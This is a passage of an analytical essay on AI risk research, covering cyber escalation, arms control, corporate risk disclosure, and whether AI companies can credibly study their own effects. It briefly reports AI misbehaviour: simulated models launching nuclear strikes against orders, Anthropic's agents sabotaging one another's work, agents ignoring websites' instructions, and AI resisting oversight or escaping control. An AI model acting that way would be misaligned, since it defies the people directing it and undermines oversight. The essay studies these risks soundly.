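A week like that would be much more dangerous during a military crisis, because a government might mistake a bad update for an attack. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that interacting AI agents could create dependencies that make it harder to predict how a cyber incident will spread or escalate.

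The danger also depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Defenders can repair the vulnerabilities that AI finds, but attackers can exploit them. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a group of 45 agents found 266 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Repairs can also show attackers where the flaws were, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that hackers now use AI to work backwards from security fixes. If an attacker needs two days to do this and a hospital takes 30 days to install the fix, the hospital is exposed for 28 days. Installing the fix sooner shortens that period but leaves less time for testing, and a poorly tested fix can cause an outage.

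The need for defence also gives developers a reason to race. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers protection from other AI the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument works best when defenders get a new model well before attackers can get anything similar. If attackers catch up before hospitals and power companies have installed the fixes, defenders may gain very little.

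Rival governments could agree to limits, though some would be much harder to check than others. According to ABC News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed three levels of limits. The easiest to agree on is a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the potential destruction but left each side with a deterrent.

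AI systems are harder to inspect than missiles were. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for a dangerous AI system. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they could not tell from the count whether the chips were being used to train a translation service or a system for planning attacks.

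Under another proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempted it. This could discourage a reckless bid for power, but it would also give states reason to suspect sabotage whenever a system failed without explanation. If a bad update shut down a government's main data centre, the government might mistake the failure for an attack and retaliate.

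Crisis communication could reduce that danger. Anthropic has suggested that an AI hotline might connect companies with governments or with one another, as well as governments with each other. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese port's computers without instructions. The company might know before the US government did that the agent was its own, and could tell the port how to stop it. But a real attacker could call and claim that the break-in was an accident, so the company would need to send records that the other side could check. The two governments would have to agree in advance on what those records should contain.

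### What simulated crises can show

Researchers have used language models to simulate such crises. Fujimoto and Benz describe work by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played national leaders while another model generated the consequences of their decisions. All five showed some escalation, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including launching nuclear strikes against orders. These results are good reasons not to let such models make military decisions, but they show little about what human leaders would do. The models are also old, so researchers should repeat the tests on current ones.

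A model may also choose badly because it has misunderstood the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race. Models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs. Relabeling the moves could change their choices, even though the game was the same. Before anyone treats a simulated nuclear launch as a strategic choice, they should check that the model correctly tracked what had happened so far and that it makes the same choice when the wording changes.

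Exercises with real officials avoid some of these problems, but the officials know that nobody will die, and the organisers decide which events they face. Organisers also usually run too few exercises to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. If ten exercises ended without escalation, the true escalation rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 26%, using a 95% confidence limit. Exercises are much better for finding practical gaps, such as a control room where nobody knows who is authorised to disconnect the AI.

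## Turning findings into protection

Finding a gap in a control room's procedures protects people only once the power company closes it. The people who discover a danger can seldom act on it themselves, so a research programme also has to consider who can.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, look for safeguards along a chain of five events. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and that harm has wider effects. Developers and governments can intervene in the first two, for example by training a model to refuse some requests or by limiting who can use it. Adaptation takes what AI can do and who has it as given, and works on the other three:

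- Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or less attractive.
- Defence makes the use less likely to cause the first harm.
- Remedy limits the damage after the first harm has occurred.

Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation to AI partly because restrictions on models get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later one company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses, since a filter that keeps a terrorist from getting answers about viruses may also block a biology student.

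Suppose someone clones an election official's voice and phones 200,000 voters to tell them that polling day has moved. If 5% believe the call and 80% of those then fail to vote, 8,000 people lose their vote. The effects in the table are invented, and each safeguard applies on top of the ones above it:

| Step | Safeguard | Assumed effect | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 8,000 |
| Avoid | Phone companies block callers they cannot identify | Half the calls get through | 4,000 |
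| Defend | Officials warn voters and publicise the real date | Half as many listeners believe the call | 2,000 |
| Remedy | Officials keep the polls open for an extra day | Half the voters who would have missed the election vote after all | 1,000 |

If one safeguard fails completely, the other two still keep the loss to 2,000 votes. But real safeguards may provide less combined protection than these, because a caller who can't get through by phone may switch to text messages.

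The example also shows why claims of impact need care. Each of these safeguards would save 4,000 votes on its own. Three teams that each tested a different one could therefore claim a total of 12,000 votes saved, although only 8,000 were at risk.

In extreme cases officials could rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done after other irregularities. Bernardi and colleagues advise caution about reruns. A losing candidate could blame fake recordings to get a second chance, so officials would need good evidence that the calls had changed the result.

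For some risks, the remedy may come too late or not at all. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a society that hands important decisions to AI without effective human oversight. They suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. This would work only if the agencies did not depend on the same AI. After an AI-enabled coup, there might be no independent agency left, and protection would have to come almost entirely from avoidance and defence. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to prompt ideas and do not claim that any particular safeguard works.

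They call a society resilient if it can repeatedly assess risks and possible responses, carry out the best responses, and measure the results. Bengio and colleagues use the word similarly and describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

The cycle often stalls at the last step, when societies have to act on the findings. Societies took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why societies may not carry out a known response: people don't share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack money or expertise, or countries fail to coordinate. The objection that research is too slow therefore also applies to the time it takes to act on published findings.

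### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers who work on the models themselves have also become more interested in what happens when prevention fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out an agenda that grew out of a meeting in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including academics and staff of AI companies and government institutes. The 2025 edition had three pillars: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling those systems after deployment. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth, because growing numbers of misuse incidents and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

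Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a large part of the problem. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, hospitals and power companies may therefore have less than a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

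The new pillar has three parts:

- **Monitoring.** Researchers would track where people run AI, what they use it for and which content it produced. They would also develop measures of how much AI companies rely on their own models for research and safety checks.
- **Incident response.** Governments and companies would prepare for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats, and share reports of incidents, as rival aircraft manufacturers share accident data. Other aims are to repair software faster and help institutions recover from disruption.
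- **Infrastructure for AI agents.** Agents would carry credentials that identify them, and might build up reputations or make contracts under common rules. Work on identification is furthest along, though some popular agents ignore websites' instructions to keep out. Tools for detecting and correcting harmful behaviour are less developed.

Casper and Mindermann limit the agenda to technical research. Excluding policy research makes it easier for people from rival countries and companies to agree, but it leaves a gap where resilience depends on institutions. For example, an agent's credentials are of little use if no court has decided who is liable for what the agent does.

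Several prominent incidents in the past year were of kinds that researchers had predicted and known how to mitigate for years, but market incentives were too weak to make companies act. Similarly, methods for marking AI-generated content exist, and the main obstacle is now the lack of a common standard that companies adopt. For problems like these, a rule requiring the safeguard or a buyer who insists on it would probably add more protection than another technical paper.

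The agenda is also better suited to sudden harms than to slow ones. The three priorities in its summary concern misuse, open-weight models and AI that resists oversight. Casper and Mindermann describe effects on work, education and equality as diffuse and hard to study, and ask mainly for better ways to measure them.

### What the UK grants paid for

Britain has funded some of this work directly. According to *Strengthening AI resilience*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 20 projects received seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed more than 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel assessed before AISI made the final choice.

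A team at the University of Nottingham is working out how to investigate and learn from AI incidents that affect whole systems. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute are studying whether AI-made disinformation could cause public disorder during a security incident. Other teams are examining how automation affects operators' skills, training union members to recognise AI risks, and testing how AI agents behave in telephone networks.

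AISI promised insights within 12 months. It does not appear to have published an overall account of what the projects found, although individual teams may have reported their own results. A page on each project would be enough if it named the finding, the organisation that used it and what that organisation did with it. Without that information, another government could copy the selection process without knowing whether the grants made anyone safer.

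Some projects' findings can be put into practice more directly than others. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, co-leads a project on AI in high-hazard workplaces. If the project finds a dangerous practice, people at the regulator will already know about it, and the regulator can act on it. A study of how agents cooperate in games is much further from practical use, though that alone is no reason to reject basic research.

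### Which risks companies acknowledge

Many other findings require large companies to act. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They checked whether each company acknowledged any of the 24 risks that 272 experts had rated in the researchers' earlier Delphi study.

Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none, compared with an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. The top 100 most often acknowledged discrimination (41%), weapons and cyberattacks (35%), and fraud (29%). Only 6% mentioned overreliance on AI, and 3% mentioned inequality or unemployment.

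Companies were not clearly more likely to acknowledge risks that the experts had rated as more severe. Of the top 100 companies, 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, 16% false information and 4% dangerous capabilities. None acknowledged competitive dynamics or power centralisation, the other two of the five risks rated most severe. Companies with the most responsibility for a risk were no more likely to mention it. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment.

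A company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, so its silence is weak evidence that it is doing nothing. A paragraph in an annual report may also change nothing inside the company. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some action on AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three reported action without naming any of the 24 risks. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange in December 2025.

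The pattern makes sense if companies write mainly for investors. Fraud can cost a bank money, so the bank has reason to mention it. If AI concentrates power in a few companies, the company writing the report may benefit. Voluntary reports are most likely to omit harms that fall mostly on other people.

Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of risks, on risks specific to their sector and role, and on which precautions address which risk. They cite research on climate reporting to show that disclosure can change behaviour. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Influence is harder to report than emissions, which companies can measure in tonnes of carbon dioxide. A comparable rule on influence might require AI companies to list the public services that could not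 run for a day without them.

Even with a good disclosure rule, companies would not be the right ones to act on every finding. A bank can train its staff to spot cloned voices, but only a competition authority can block a merger that would give one firm most of a country's computing power.

### Four tests for a research programme

Suppose a team asks for £200,000 to study whether AI makes radiologists worse at reading scans. A funder could ask for four things:

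1. **A stated causal path.** Doctors who rely on AI practise less, so they lose skill and miss more tumours when the AI fails. Researchers can check each step separately.
2. **An indicator that could prove it wrong.** If doctors who have used AI for a year read scans unaided as well as a randomly chosen group who have not, the claim about lost skill fails. The number of hospitals using AI would not do, because it could rise whether or not anyone lost skill.
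3. **A named user of the result.** "Policymakers" is too vague. The head of radiology who sets next year's rota is a user, and the team can ask what evidence that person needs and by when.
4. **Evidence of a changed decision.** The new rota includes sessions without AI, while similar hospitals that never saw the results have kept their old rotas.

The fourth test could be unfair to research that rightly supports the existing policy. To avoid this, the team can ask the user beforehand what they would do after each possible result. If the user would do the same thing whatever the result, the study can't improve that decision.

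A simple calculation shows how much depends on the user. Suppose a health ministry could require practice without AI at a cost of £10 million. If AI erodes doctors' skills, the practice prevents £30 million of harm, and otherwise it prevents none. The ministry thinks there is a 25% chance that skills erode. The expected benefit is then £7.5 million, less than the cost, so the ministry does nothing. A study that settled the question would let it pay for practice only if practice was worthwhile:

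value of the study = 0.25 × (£30 million − £10 million) = £5 million

That is 25 times the cost of the grant. If there is only a one in ten chance that the ministry will act on the result, the value falls to £500,000. If the ministry will ignore the result, the study has no value for this decision.

Counting papers is still the most common shortcut for measuring a research project's impact, because it is easy and papers appear before a grant ends. Papers show that a team has worked and perhaps that other researchers found the work interesting. Citations in government documents are a little better as a measure, but officials sometimes cite research to support a choice they have already made.

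Another common failure is to list risks without ranking them. A funder can use a list of 40 dangers to justify almost any project, so no error in the list would matter to them. The Singapore Consensus came from a large group that, understandably, did not all agree on how to rank their aims, so a funder who uses it still has to do the ranking.

People can also credit a programme for a quiet period that was due to luck. If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 77% chance that five years will pass without one even if nobody does anything to prevent it. Funders of protection against rare disasters therefore need evidence about the steps that should reduce harm, such as how quickly staff took over in a drill.

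Companies make similar mistakes when they describe the benefits of their own work. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. The number of flaws repaired before attackers could use them would be a better measure of the benefit.

### Whether companies can study their own effects

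The Anthropic Institute has an advantage on the third test because the most obvious user of its research is the company that employs its researchers. It combines three Anthropic teams that test the limits of models, study how people use them and track their economic effects. One of its first recruits, Zoë Hitzig, has the job of connecting economic research to model training. If her colleagues found that a chatbot gave harmful career advice, they could help change the next model, whereas an outside academic with the same finding would have to persuade the company to listen.

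The Institute also has data that outsiders lack, and Anthropic promises that it will report candidly. Some published results support that promise, including the unwelcome findings that retraining would probably fall short in a crisis and that Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another's work.

But unwelcome results can also serve a company's interests. A study showing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises the model, and may strengthen the case for rules the company wants. Anthropic expanded its public policy team when it launched the Institute, and has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). The group can't use the money to support or oppose candidates. These activities don't make any finding false, but a company's openness about danger doesn't by itself prove that its research is independent.

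The larger problem is that readers can't see what a company leaves out. Suppose it completes 20 studies and ten find harm. If it publishes only four of those, along with all ten that found no harm, readers will see harm in 29% of the published studies instead of 50%, even if each one is accurate. Anthropic could largely answer the suspicion that it publishes selectively by announcing each study before it has results and later explaining any that it did not publish.

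Anthropic's review of its own progress raises the same issue. Its *Public Benefit Report* page sets out five goals against which the company assesses itself, including that "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". Daniela Amodei acknowledges the difficulty and writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a closing commentary. Its trustees have no direct financial reason to flatter the company, but they rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them.

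Some critics see a much deeper conflict of interest. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape control. They also say the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. If they are right, the Institute's research helps make the brand valuable, and its staff have reason to avoid the question of whether Anthropic should be building these systems at all.

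The range of signatories makes the statement harder to dismiss. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that they include safety researchers, AI ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Stephen Casper, one of the lead writers of the Singapore Consensus, also signed. But some signatories have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which promotes open models, and Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company.

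*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given to similar criticism in October. Amodei argues that a company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that a company behind the frontier has far less influence. As evidence, he lists steps that lost Anthropic money or political support, such as backing a California safety law, putting strict biological safeguards on its models and delaying the release of Mythos. He admits to some mistakes and considers harsh criticism of large AI companies healthy. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic took these losses, but thinks that in several cases it had little choice because of other considerations.

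This argument is about whether Anthropic should be in the AI race, and neither side's case settles whether its research is reliable. A company can make real sacrifices for safety and still withhold an embarrassing study, or break a promise and still measure job losses correctly. The signatories do not identify a false finding by the Institute, and Amodei's list does not show that the published findings are complete. Readers have to judge each study by how far others can check it.

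Outside researchers can also have conflicts of interest. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded *Unmitigated?* and reviewed its design, and some of the companies in the sample help fund MIT FutureTech. Saeri and colleagues disclose these ties, state that no funder influenced the analysis, and have put their data and code online. Anyone who suspects bias can repeat the work, which is seldom possible with a company's study of private conversations.

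Opening usage data to outsiders would help, but it could expose what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Casper and Mindermann list privacy among the main obstacles, along with the lack of systems for sharing results and the difficulty of inferring real effects from usage records. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report overall usage statistics. These protect privacy well, but researchers can't use them to answer questions that the rule's writers didn't anticipate.

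Arrangements for access differ mainly in who controls each stage:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the researchers | What they can see | Who decides whether to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own team | The company | Potentially everything | The company |
| Anthropic's project with three outside groups | The company | Summaries of conversations | The outside groups |
| Required statistics | Anyone can use them | Totals only | The law |
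| A public body with a legal right to data (hypothetical) | The public body | Records under strict privacy rules | The public body |

As a compromise, outside researchers could write the questions and run their analysis on the company's computers, which would return only totals. An independent auditor could inspect a small sample of the conversations to check that the analysis had classified them correctly. This would keep private messages out of the researchers' hands and prevent the company from choosing more flattering questions.

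If a public body had a legal right to the data, the company could no longer choose which researchers see it, but governments have interests too. A ministry that uses AI to decide who receives benefits may not want anyone to study how often citizens overturn its decisions. A body that answers to parliament, and whose budget ministers can't cut in retaliation, would be better able to study both the companies and the state.
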